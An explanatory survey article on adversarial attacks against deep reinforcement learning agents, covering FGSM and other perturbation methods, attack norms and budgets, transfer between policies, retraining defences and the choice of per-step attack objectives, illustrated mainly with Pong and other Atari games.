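# Attack goals, budgets and timing for deep reinforcement learning agents

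## What must a reader know about adversarial examples and learning agents?

An adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent is a deliberate change to what the agent observes, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the agent perform badly or do what the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is called "deep" when a neural network does the learning. In 2017, several research groups used methods for fooling image classifiers to attack agents that play Atari video games. The methods needed little change, but the vocabulary fit less well because a classifier makes one decision about one picture, while an agent makes a series of decisions, each of which can affect what happens next.

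### Adversarial examples in image classification

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a trained classifier f, an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that they chose. They then searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and on every network they studied they found changes that a person can hardly see. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich after changes that averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, yet about half were still classified correctly, while crafted changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.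 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition of an adversarial example.

The search just described is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful.

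Researchers mostly use one of four norms to define the "smallest" change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, L0 is the number of pixels changed, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. In practice, an attacker often sets a limit ε on the norm and looks for the most harmful change within it, rather than the smallest change that succeeds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

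The cheapest such method, and the one most of the early work on agents used, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined its perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and J for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In words: move every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever way raises the error. (A targeted version moves the pixels so as to lower the loss for the label the attacker wants.)

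The formula is derived by treating the model as linear, so that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign then changes the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with n even when ε stays fixed. A typical Atari agent takes in 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers at each step, so many invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the output. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the reasoning to hold. With ε = 0.25, the method raised a simple digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. FGSM is fast but imprecise because it takes only one step along one gradient, so a network that withstands it may still fall to a slower search.

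Two methods slower than FGSM recur in the work on agents. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian saliency map method (JSMA), which finds the input features that most strongly push the output towards the target label and changes only those, about 4% of all input features on average in its first tests. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that falls to zero once the model outputs the target label, so it tends to find much smaller perturbations than FGSM but takes much more computing time.

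All three need gradients, and therefore the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box otherwise. Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network often fools another trained for the same job, though how often varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues fed examples built for one digit network to others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. A black-box attacker can train a stand-in network, craft perturbations on it and rely on transfer to the victim. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) used this method against a game-playing agent. Black-box attackers can also differ in how much they know. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested one attacker who knew everything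 about the victim's training except the random starting weights, and another who did not even know the learning algorithm. Both could use the game to train a stand-in.

The attacks described so far are test-time attacks, also called evasion, which target a network that has finished learning. A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts the learning. Poisoning a classifier means tampering with a fixed collection of images. An agent gathers its own training data by acting, so an attacker can alter each observation as it arrives.

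### States, actions and rewards in Pong

Pong is the standard task for testing attacks in this literature. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of a screen and hit a ball back and forth. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) uses Pong partly because agents can learn to play it optimally, which makes it hard to attribute a loss under attack to a weak agent.

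The state is the full situation of the game at one moment, including the ball's speed and direction. The agent receives only an observation, an image of the screen, and a single image cannot show which way the ball is travelling. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore gave its network the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Many papers loosely call these stacked frames the state. The difference matters for attacks because perturbing the observation does not move the real ball.

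At each step the agent picks an action. Pong has six Atari joystick actions, but Kos and Song (2017) checked them by hand in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and found only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. The reward in Pong is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It may be deterministic, always giving the same action for the same input, or stochastic, giving a probability for each action.

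An episode is one complete game, and the return is the total reward over it, which in Pong means points won minus points lost. During learning, algorithms usually discount later rewards:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ slightly below 1. Behzadan and Munir used γ = 0.99, at which a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of a point scored at once.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The Q-values of "up" and "down" differ widely when the ball is about to reach the paddle's edge, but they are nearly equal when the ball is on the other side of the screen, because the agent has time to correct itself. Much of the later work on timing relies on this difference between states.

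### Three ways to train an agent

A deep Q-network (DQN) has one output per action and learns to make each output match the action's Q-value. Its finished policy is deterministic: take the action with the highest output. After each step that leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, training pulls Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′. This means the network learns partly from its own estimates, which is unstable, and DQN has two devices to steady it. A replay memory stores past steps and supplies random samples of them for training, so that the network does not learn from long runs of almost identical frames. A target network, the Q̂ in the formula, is a copy of the main network that stays frozen for a fixed number of steps before the algorithm refreshes it. Both return in training-time attacks, since a perturbed observation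 enters the memory and shifts the target. DQN papers also write ε for the probability of a random exploratory move, which has nothing to do with the attacker's limit.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. A3C trains an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates V(s). Many copies of the agent play in parallel, and their varied experience stabilizes training, as the replay memory does in DQN. An attacker with white-box access to an A3C agent can use both outputs as hints about which moments of a game matter.

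Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from the 2015 paper of the same name, also trains a stochastic policy. It limits how far each update can move the policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It does this because, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, even a small change in a network's weights can greatly change its behaviour. TRPO's analysis is still used, for example in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), which deals with agents built from language models.

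### Where the classifier vocabulary stops fitting

An attacker can ignore all this and treat each frame as a separate picture whose "label" is the chosen action. Huang and colleagues did so, and their attacks worked, so the mismatches below do not protect agents. They do affect what an attacker should aim for and how much of the effort is wasted. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes most of these mismatches.

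The first problem is that no step comes with a correct label, because an agent learns only which actions bring reward. FGSM needs a label y, so Huang and colleagues used the victim's own top choice, assuming that the victim plays well. Changing the action doesn't necessarily do harm, either. In Pong, the new action may have the same effect as the original, or the change may come when the ball is far away. Unlike labels, actions have a natural order from best to worst, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) bases its definition of an attack on that order.

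An agent's observations are also correlated. Successive frames of a game are nearly the same picture, while a classifier's test images are normally unrelated. This both helps and hurts the attacker. Kos and Song could reuse one perturbation over several frames, but Lin and colleagues argued that an attacker who disturbs every frame is more likely to be caught.

Attacks on agents also involve feedback, because a wrong move changes what the agent observes afterwards, whereas a misclassified photograph does not affect the next one. The attacker therefore cannot prepare a full set of perturbations from a recording of a normal game, since the game will differ from the recording after the first successful perturbation. Feedback also lets the attacker plan ahead, using one wrong move to set up the next.

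An attack on a learning agent may not do harm until much later. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that feedback on an action can arrive thousands of steps after it. A classifier's error can be counted immediately, but an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way in a game like Pong doesn't lose a point until the ball goes past, and sometimes the mistake makes no difference to the score.

Last, the attacker has to decide when to act. Each step of an L-step episode can be attacked or left alone, which gives 2^L possible schedules, not counting the choice of perturbations. Kos and Song's figures imply Pong episodes of about 1,250 frames, which gives roughly 10^376 schedules. That is too many to search, so every timing method is a heuristic. An example from Lin and colleagues shows that timing matters. A perturbation at step 84, with the ball close to the paddle, turned "up" into "down" and the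 agent missed, while one at step 25 made no difference to the reward.

### The founding papers

Which paper came first depends on what one counts. Behzadan and Munir posted theirs in January 2017. Huang and colleagues posted theirs a month later, described an earlier report as an attack on training, and called their own work the first on adversarial examples at test time. Kos and Song posted their paper in May, but they wrote that they had worked concurrently and independently and had submitted to the same conference workshop as Huang and colleagues, so the posting date is a poor guide to when they did the work.

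The later paper *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) treats the test-time papers as extensions of Behzadan and Munir's, and credits Kos and Song with disrupting training. This seems inconsistent with what Kos and Song describe. They attacked agents that had finished training, and perturbed observations during retraining only to make the agents more resistant.

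| Posted | Paper | Victims | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Behzadan and Munir | DQN, Pong | Perturbations during training that teach the victim the attacker's policy |
| February 2017 | Huang and colleagues | DQN, A3C and TRPO, four Atari games | FGSM on every frame, white-box and black-box |
| March 2017 | Lin and colleagues | DQN and A3C, five Atari games | Attacks at selected steps, and attacks that lure the victim to a chosen state |
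| May 2017 | Kos and Song | A3C, Pong | Timing by the victim's value function |
| December 2017 | Pattanaik and colleagues | DQN variants and other agents, simulated control tasks | Attacks that aim for the worst action |
| May 2018 | Tretschk and colleagues | DQN, Pong | Perturbations that make the victim pursue a different reward |

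## What happened when image attacks were applied to every frame an agent sees?

Huang and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation to every input that trained agents received while playing. This might not have worked as well as it does on photographs. The algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which situations an agent learns from, and some algorithms might produce policies that resist attack. Two agents trained on the same game may also rely on different features of the screen, so a perturbation built for one might have no effect on the other.

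### A label for every frame

With no true label to work from, Huang and colleagues put the victim's own most probable action, a\*, in its place. The cross-entropy loss then reduces to

J = −log π(a\* | x)

where π(a\* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to a\* when it receives the input x. Raising J lowers that probability, and the attacker doesn't need to know which action will take its place. The device was not new. Attackers of image classifiers had already used it when they lacked the true labels.

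DQN needed one more step. Its policy simply picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters which action that is. The gradient is therefore zero for almost all inputs, and FGSM has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues got around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

y(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. Two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, for example, get probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, and these move a little whenever a pixel does. Following the gradient of J then lowers the Q-value of a\* relative to a weighted average over all the actions. The softmax served only to craft the perturbation. During play, the victim still took the action with the highest Q-value.

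The substitute label is the victim's favourite action, so if that action is a mistake, the attack may push the victim towards a better one. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, still explains the method on the assumption that the attacked policy is optimal. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that even against an optimal policy, making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely.

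### Three ways to spend the same ε

Huang and colleagues also wanted to know whether it is better to change every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot, so they derived a version of FGSM for each of three norms. Below, g is the gradient of J with respect to the input and d is the number of values in the input, which is 28,224 for four frames of 84 × 84 pixels.

| Norm | Perturbation η | Limit | Limit at ε = 0.001 |
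|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε for each value | 0.001 |
| L2 | ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε√d for the length of η | 0.168 |
| L1 | Push the values with the largest gradients as far as they go, until the budget runs out | εd for the sum of all changes | 28.2 |

The L2 and L1 limits equal the L2 and L1 norms of a perturbation that shifts every value by exactly ε. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so turning a black pixel white uses 1 unit of the L1 limit. An L1 attacker with ε = 0.001 can therefore switch about 28 values, or one in a thousand, between black and white. That is about seven per frame if spread evenly, enough to draw a small object. In one of the Pong examples, the best L1 perturbation drew a false ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

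Comparing the attacks at equal ε favours L1, because its limit allows the widest range of perturbations. Any perturbation that meets the L∞ limit also meets the L2 limit, and any that meets the L2 limit also meets the L1 limit.

The L∞ attack at ε = 0.001 shifts each pixel value by about a quarter of one 8-bit grey level. The change is invisible, but storing the picture in an ordinary 8-bit image file removes it. This makes the attack hard to deliver, because the attacker has to alter the numbers just before they enter the network. Huang and colleagues suggested that attackers might one day paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car. Making a few large changes to the image resembles that scenario more than making thousands of tiny ones.

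### Results on four Atari games

The attacked agents played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, Huang and colleagues trained five policies with each of DQN, A3C and TRPO, starting from different random weights. They kept the policies that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations, up to three for each game and algorithm. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy that qualified. All the policies had the same network architecture. The game repeated each chosen action for four frames, so "every frame" here means every input on which the agent chooses an action. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

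The attacks worked on every game and algorithm tested. In many cases an L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. L1 attacks did the most damage at a given ε, though part of that advantage comes from the scaling. Later work needed even fewer pixels. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) reports a significant drop in return for all four policies tested in Breakout after changes to 0.01% of the input, which would be about three values out of 28,224. The attacker saw only the policy's inputs and action probabilities, not its gradients.

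DQN policies were the most susceptible, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, notes that DQN's policy is deterministic, while A3C and TRPO train stochastic ones. This difference may explain the result. If a perturbation makes a different action rank slightly above the others, a deterministic policy takes that action every time, but a stochastic policy takes it only slightly more often than before. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

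Later studies have not consistently reproduced the ranking either. Lin and colleagues, who used the Carlini–Wagner method, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games. The exception was Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. Lin and colleagues suggested that A3C agents resist better because they play better. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, ran FGSM against DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a successor to TRPO) and found almost no difference. All four fell from about 20 points to about −20 in Pong, where the minimum is −21, and lost roughly 90% of their return in Breakout. Their L2 limit was 1.5. If their pixel values also run from 0 to 1, that is about nine times what Huang and colleagues allowed at ε = 0.001, and a budget that large may hide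 differences that a smaller one would show.

### Perturbations built on another policy

Huang and colleagues tested two black-box attackers by computing perturbations on one policy and using them against another. For one attacker, the same algorithm had trained both policies, and for the other, different algorithms had. The researchers tried every pairing of the top-performing policies.

Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less. Perturbations lost some of their effect when transferred between two policies trained with the same algorithm, and more when transferred between algorithms. Even then, they still significantly reduced the return in most games, particularly at larger ε. L1 perturbations lost almost none of their effect between algorithms for most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because they change what the picture shows. A false ball could mislead any agent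 that has learned to follow the ball, while the best pattern of tiny pixel changes depends more on the details of one network.

A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir had found that more than 70% of the perturbations they built for one Pong DQN also affected a second one. Their test was easier because the second network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same stored experience, whereas each of Huang and colleagues' agents had gathered its own. The 70% is also a share of individual perturbations, so it doesn't measure how many points an agent would lose over a game.

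Huang et al.'s black-box attacker had a stand-in with the same architecture as the victim, an advantage that a real attacker may not have. He et al. used stand-ins with different architectures, and their results depended heavily on the game. The table gives the range of average returns across their four algorithms.

| Game | No attack | FGSM with the victim's weights | FGSM with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
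| Pong | 19.8 to 21.0 | −20.5 to −19.6 | 18.4 to 20.3 |
| Breakout | 356 to 427 | 34 to 41 | 118 to 130 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 to 3,864 | 401 to 470 | 2,015 to 2,307 |

In Pong, the transferred attack reduced the victim's return by less than 1.5 points, while in Breakout it still removed about two-thirds of the return. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) likewise reports that different attack methods performed similarly on the same game but that their effectiveness varied greatly between games. This early evidence shows that attacks can transfer between policies, but it is a poor guide to how much damage they will do in a new game or against an unfamiliar network.

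A more careful search for the perturbation does not necessarily help. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) compared one-step FGSM with a multi-step version that uses momentum. They were surprised that the multi-step version did no better on transferred attacks, and suspected that it fits the perturbation too closely to the stand-in model.

### Random noise and retraining

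None of this shows that the perturbation has to be adversarial. Perhaps any disturbance of a clean Atari screen would do. Kos and Song checked this with an A3C agent that played Pong from a 42 × 42 grey image. They disturbed every frame, either with FGSM or with random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and β. Noise with β up to 0.02 made little difference, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely degraded play. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels. They tested ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005, which are 50 and 10 times smaller than the β that did serious harm. (They call FGSM an order of magnitude more effective than noise in their introduction, but "orders of magnitude" more effective where they report the experiment.)

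The linear argument behind FGSM would predict a gap of about this size. Random shifts partly cancel out, so their combined effect on the output grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. FGSM's shifts all push the output the same way, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With 1,764 inputs, FGSM's effect would be about 42 times as large.

The comparison covers one game and one algorithm, and other agents were more fragile. Inkawhich and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on four Atari games and found that even small uniform noise significantly hurt them. They argued that the agents overfit to clean pictures because Atari frames have none of the noise or lighting changes found in photographs. When they trained agents with noise and attacked those, the adversarial perturbations still greatly reduced the agents' rewards. Sensitivity to noise may therefore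 exaggerate the results on ordinary Atari agents, but it doesn't account for them.

Kos and Song also tried to make their trained agent more resistant by retraining it with every frame disturbed, either by noise at β = 0.05 or 0.1 or by FGSM at ε = 0.001 or 0.005. Once the agent played well again, they stopped training and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough of either disturbance during retraining, the agent could withstand certain levels of FGSM, including perturbations much larger than those it had trained on. Retraining with FGSM seemed to work better than retraining with noise.

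They called these results preliminary and warned that a retrained agent may still be vulnerable to slower, optimisation-based attacks such as the Carlini–Wagner method. Another of their experiments gives some support to that warning. They moved away from a single frame in the FGSM direction and in a random direction, and recorded which action the policy chose at each point. The resulting map was fragmented, with different actions close together, even after they merged actions that have the same effect in Pong. Retraining seemed to fragment the map further, though it should have made the map smoother if the agent had become stable around each image. This evidence is limited because it comes from one frame.

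Later tests confirmed the warning. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a DQN that had trained with half its frames under attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one. The extra training lowered the DQN's Pong score without an attack to 10.1, compared with 21 for an ordinary DQN. It gave no protection against ten steps of PGD with ε = 1/255, under which both agents scored −21. Agents that did resist FGSM showed the same weakness in tests by He and colleagues. FGSM lowered the scores of their adversarially trained Pong agents by only about two points or less, but EDGE, which uses the Carlini–Wagner method, lowered them to between 10.1 and −3.0.

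Zhang and colleagues developed a better defence by training another DQN with a penalty that applies when a perturbation within the limit could change, or nearly change, the agent's top action. That agent still scored 21 in Pong under the same PGD attack. Like Huang and colleagues' attack, the penalty uses the agent's own top action as the correct label.

### Why Lin and colleagues called it the uniform attack

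Lin and colleagues called Huang and colleagues' method the uniform attack because it perturbs every step. They described it as preliminary and as a direct extension of attacks on classifiers. They criticized it, but not for failing to lower scores.

They objected first that the attack counts any wrong output as a success, as attacks on classifiers do, when an attack on an agent should be judged by how much reward it takes away. Huang and colleagues' loss goes up whenever a\* becomes less likely, regardless of which action replaces it, so an attack on a frame of Pong can do very well by this measure without reducing the victim's reward.

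The uniform attack also computes each frame's perturbation independently, ignoring the links between steps, so it can set up a later loss only by accident. Because rewards are sparse in many games, many of the perturbations fall on steps where they change nothing.

Lin and colleagues claimed that perturbing every frame makes an attack easier to detect, but they did not test this with a detector, and Huang and colleagues left detection to future work. He and colleagues later ran two detectors on 1,000 perturbed inputs per attack. In Pong, the detectors caught 83% and 77% of the FGSM examples. At those rates, either detector would almost certainly flag an attack on every frame within a few steps, but a detector is useful only if it also rarely flags clean frames. Kos and Song wanted to perturb fewer frames because that makes an attack easier to carry out. They tried fixed schedules and a rule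 based on the victim's value function.

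## What should an attacker minimise when no single action is simply wrong?

The uniform attack makes the victim's favourite action less likely and leaves the consequences to chance. An attacker whose goal is reward degradation, meaning the lowest possible return, would instead solve

minimise over ν: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where ν is the attacker's rule for replacing each observation s with a perturbed one, ν(s), that stays within the per-step budget ε. E stands for the average over the episodes that the victim plays under that attack. The problem is hard because the damage from one perturbation depends on everything that happens afterwards, including later perturbations. Most attackers have therefore settled for a goal that they can compute one step at a time.

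### Four goals for a single step

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) sorts these step-level goals into four types. In the table, δ is the perturbation, a\* is the best action in state s, and a⁻ is the worst, usually the one with the lowest Q-value.

| Attack | Objective in state s | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-action | Minimise π(a\* ∣ s + δ) | The policy |
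| Worst-action | Maximise π(a⁻ ∣ s + δ) | The policy and Q-values |
| Lowest-Q | Minimise Σ π(a ∣ s + δ) Q(s, a), summed over actions | The policy and Q-values |
| Maximum-difference | Maximise D(π(· ∣ s + δ), π(· ∣ s)) | The policy |

D measures the distance between two probability distributions. The victim sees s + δ but acts in s, so the lowest-Q objective takes its probabilities from the perturbed observation and its Q-values from the real state.

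Huang and colleagues used the best-action goal. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed the worst-action goal, and Sun and colleagues also credit them with the lowest-Q version. These two goals are equivalent for a deterministic victim if the attacker can make the victim take the worst action within the budget. Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximum-difference attack in their 2020 paper.

With three or more actions, the goals can favour different perturbations. Suppose that the Q-values are 10, 9 and −10, and that the victim picks these actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. One perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05, and another changes them to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A best-action attacker prefers the first. It lowers the expected Q-value only from 8.85 to 8.35, because the victim mostly switches to an action that is nearly as good. The second lowers it to 3.9, and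 both the worst-action and the lowest-Q attacker would choose it. A maximum-difference attacker would choose the first, since it changes the policy more.

### Pattanaik and colleagues' worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst possible action in its current state, meaning the one with the lowest Q-value. They contrast this with image classification, where an attack succeeds if the image gets any other label, and no label is "worst". The contrast is slightly overstated, because someone could rank a classifier's errors by severity. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, for example, is worse than confusing two breeds of dog. But that ranking would have to come from outside the classifier, while an agent with a value function has already learned to rank its actions, and an attacker can use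 that ranking.

The definition only covers agents that learn a value function, and it assumes that training has brought the Q-values close to the correct ones. The paper acknowledges that this is guaranteed in the long run when an agent stores its Q-values in a table, but nobody has proved it for neural networks in general. The definition also doesn't take the return into account, so a perturbation that raises the worst action's probability from 1% to 2% counts as an attack, while one that makes the agent certain to take the second-worst action may not.

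To reach the worst action, they lower the loss

J = −log π(a⁻ | s)

whereas Huang and colleagues raise −log π(a\* | s). In classifier terms, this is a targeted attack whose target changes from one state to the next. For DQN agents, the attacker again gets the probabilities from a softmax.

The paper compares three ways of finding a perturbation:

- Naive sampling adds random noise to the observation many times. For each noisy version, the attacker works out which action the agent would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the real state. The noise that leads to the lowest value becomes the perturbation.
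- The gradient-based attack does the same check, but its candidates are steps of random length along the gradient of J.
- Stochastic gradient descent follows the gradient for the same number of steps and keeps the end point without comparing candidates.

Pattanaik and colleagues chose two small control problems in which the agent observes only a few numbers, because earlier tests had all used images and Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument ties a network's weakness to its number of inputs. In cart-pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In mountain car, it loses 1 point for each step until the car reaches its goal, up to 500 steps. The main victim was a double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values.

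The gradient-based attack did the most damage, followed by naive sampling, which beat both stochastic gradient descent and Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack. This order is hard to explain by the loss function alone, because naive sampling uses random noise and no loss function. Much of the advantage may come from testing each candidate against the Q-values before using it, which the top two attacks do and the other two don't. The paper doesn't include a best-action attack with the same check, which would have separated the effect of the check from that of the loss function.

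A second victim was more robust. It also used Q-learning, but with radial basis functions (smooth bumps spread over the range of observations) instead of a deep network. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that a deep network's output is more jagged, so a small change in the observation can more easily make the agent choose a bad action.

### Where the attacker gets the Q-values

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the attack targets agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose critic estimates Q(s, a). The attacker wants to lower Q(s, π(s + δ)), the value in the real state s of the action that the victim picks after seeing the perturbed observation s + δ. Pattanaik and colleagues instead followed the gradient of Q(s + δ, π(s + δ)), which is the value that action would have if the perturbed observation were the real state.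 Zhang and colleagues found this mistake, and the corrected attack was more successful.

The attack still depends on the critic's accuracy, since a poorly trained critic pushes the perturbation in the wrong direction. The victim's owner also may not keep the critic after training, because the agent doesn't need it to act. PPO and TRPO agents learn V(s) rather than Q(s, a), and minimising V(s + δ) finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, not necessarily one that causes a bad action.

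Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid this problem. Their Robust Sarsa attack learns a new Q-function for the victim's fixed policy from observations of its play. A penalty in the training loss keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since sharp changes give the attacker a misleading gradient. Their maximal action difference attack uses no Q-values. It searches for the observation that most changes the victim's action distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

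The case for maximising the difference rests on a theorem in the same paper. It states that the largest loss of value an attacker can cause in any state is at most

α · max D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where ŝ ranges over the allowed perturbations of s, and the maximum also runs over all states. D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|, where max|R| is the largest possible reward or penalty at a step. A policy that barely changes under perturbation therefore can't lose much, which is a good reason for a defender to keep the policy smooth.

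The theorem is a weaker reason for an attacker to maximise the change, because it gives an upper bound on the damage but no lower bound. The upper bound is also very high. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the value of a state can't fall by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the total variation distance is below about 1%.

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, points out that nothing labels an action in reinforcement learning as right or wrong. Training maximises the expected return, so Wang argues that attackers should minimise it. Because an attacker usually can't practise in the victim's environment, Wang settles for the lowest-Q objective at each step and then removes the Q-values from it. The key assumption is that an optimal stochastic policy has the softmax form

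π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/μ)

with μ > 0. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = μ log π(a | s) plus a term that is the same for every action. Minimising Σ π(a | s + δ) Q(s, a) is then equivalent to maximising

−Σ π(a | s + δ) log π(a | s)

which is the cross-entropy between the perturbed and the clean policy. In words, the attacker shifts probability towards the actions that the victim normally avoids. This needs only the policy, but it relies on the victim avoiding actions in proportion to how bad they are. A trained network may satisfy that only roughly.

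Wang compared this objective with the best-action and worst-action objectives on PPO agents in Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival, using seven steps of PGD for each. All three attacks reduced the performance of ordinary agents to almost nothing, so the test couldn't show which was strongest. Against agents trained under attack, the differences were small in Boxing, but in Space Invaders Wang's objective gave significantly lower returns than the other two. The choice of objective seems to matter mainly when the attacker can't force any action it wants, either because the victim is robust or because the budget is very small.

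### Why all four can fail

All four attacks treat each step separately. Sun and colleagues use small decision problems, like the following one, to prove that this can make each of them miss the strongest attack.

The episode starts in state s₁. Action a₁ leads to state s₂ with no reward, while a₂ ends the episode with a reward of 5. In s₂, a₁ gives a reward of 10 and a₂ gives a reward of −10, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The victim picks a₁ with probability 0.8 in s₁ and 0.9 in s₂. Without an attack, the value of s₂ is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the expected return from s₁ is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.

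Now suppose that the attacker's perturbations can shift the probability of a₁ by up to 0.1 in s₁ and up to 0.8 in s₂. In s₂, the attacker's best choice is clearly to lower the probability of a₁ from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces the value of s₂ from 8 to −8. The attacker must still choose what to do in s₁.

| Attack in s₁ | Probability of a₁ in s₁ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Make a₁ less likely | 0.7 | 0.7 × (−8) + 0.3 × 5 = −4.1 |
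| Leave s₁ alone | 0.8 | 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 5 = −5.4 |
| Make a₁ more likely | 0.9 | 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 5 = −6.7 |

The best-action attacker makes a₁ less likely because a₁ is the victim's better action in s₁, worth 8 where the alternative is worth 5. This sends the victim to the safe exit more often and away from the state where the attacker can do real harm. The attacker would have done better by doing nothing in s₁, and the strongest attack pushes the victim towards a₁.

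The worst-action and lowest-Q attackers make the same mistake. With only two actions, making the best one less likely also makes the worst one more likely and lowers the expected Q-value. The mistake comes from the Q-values, which are calculated as if the victim will act normally after the current step. If the attack continues, a₁ is worth −8 in s₁ and is the worst action available.

The maximum-difference attacker has no reason to prefer either direction, since raising and lowering the probability by 0.1 give the same total variation distance. If the attacker uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, as Zhang and colleagues did in practice, raising it counts as the larger change (0.044 against 0.026). It would then find the strongest attack, but by luck, because the divergence doesn't depend on the rewards.

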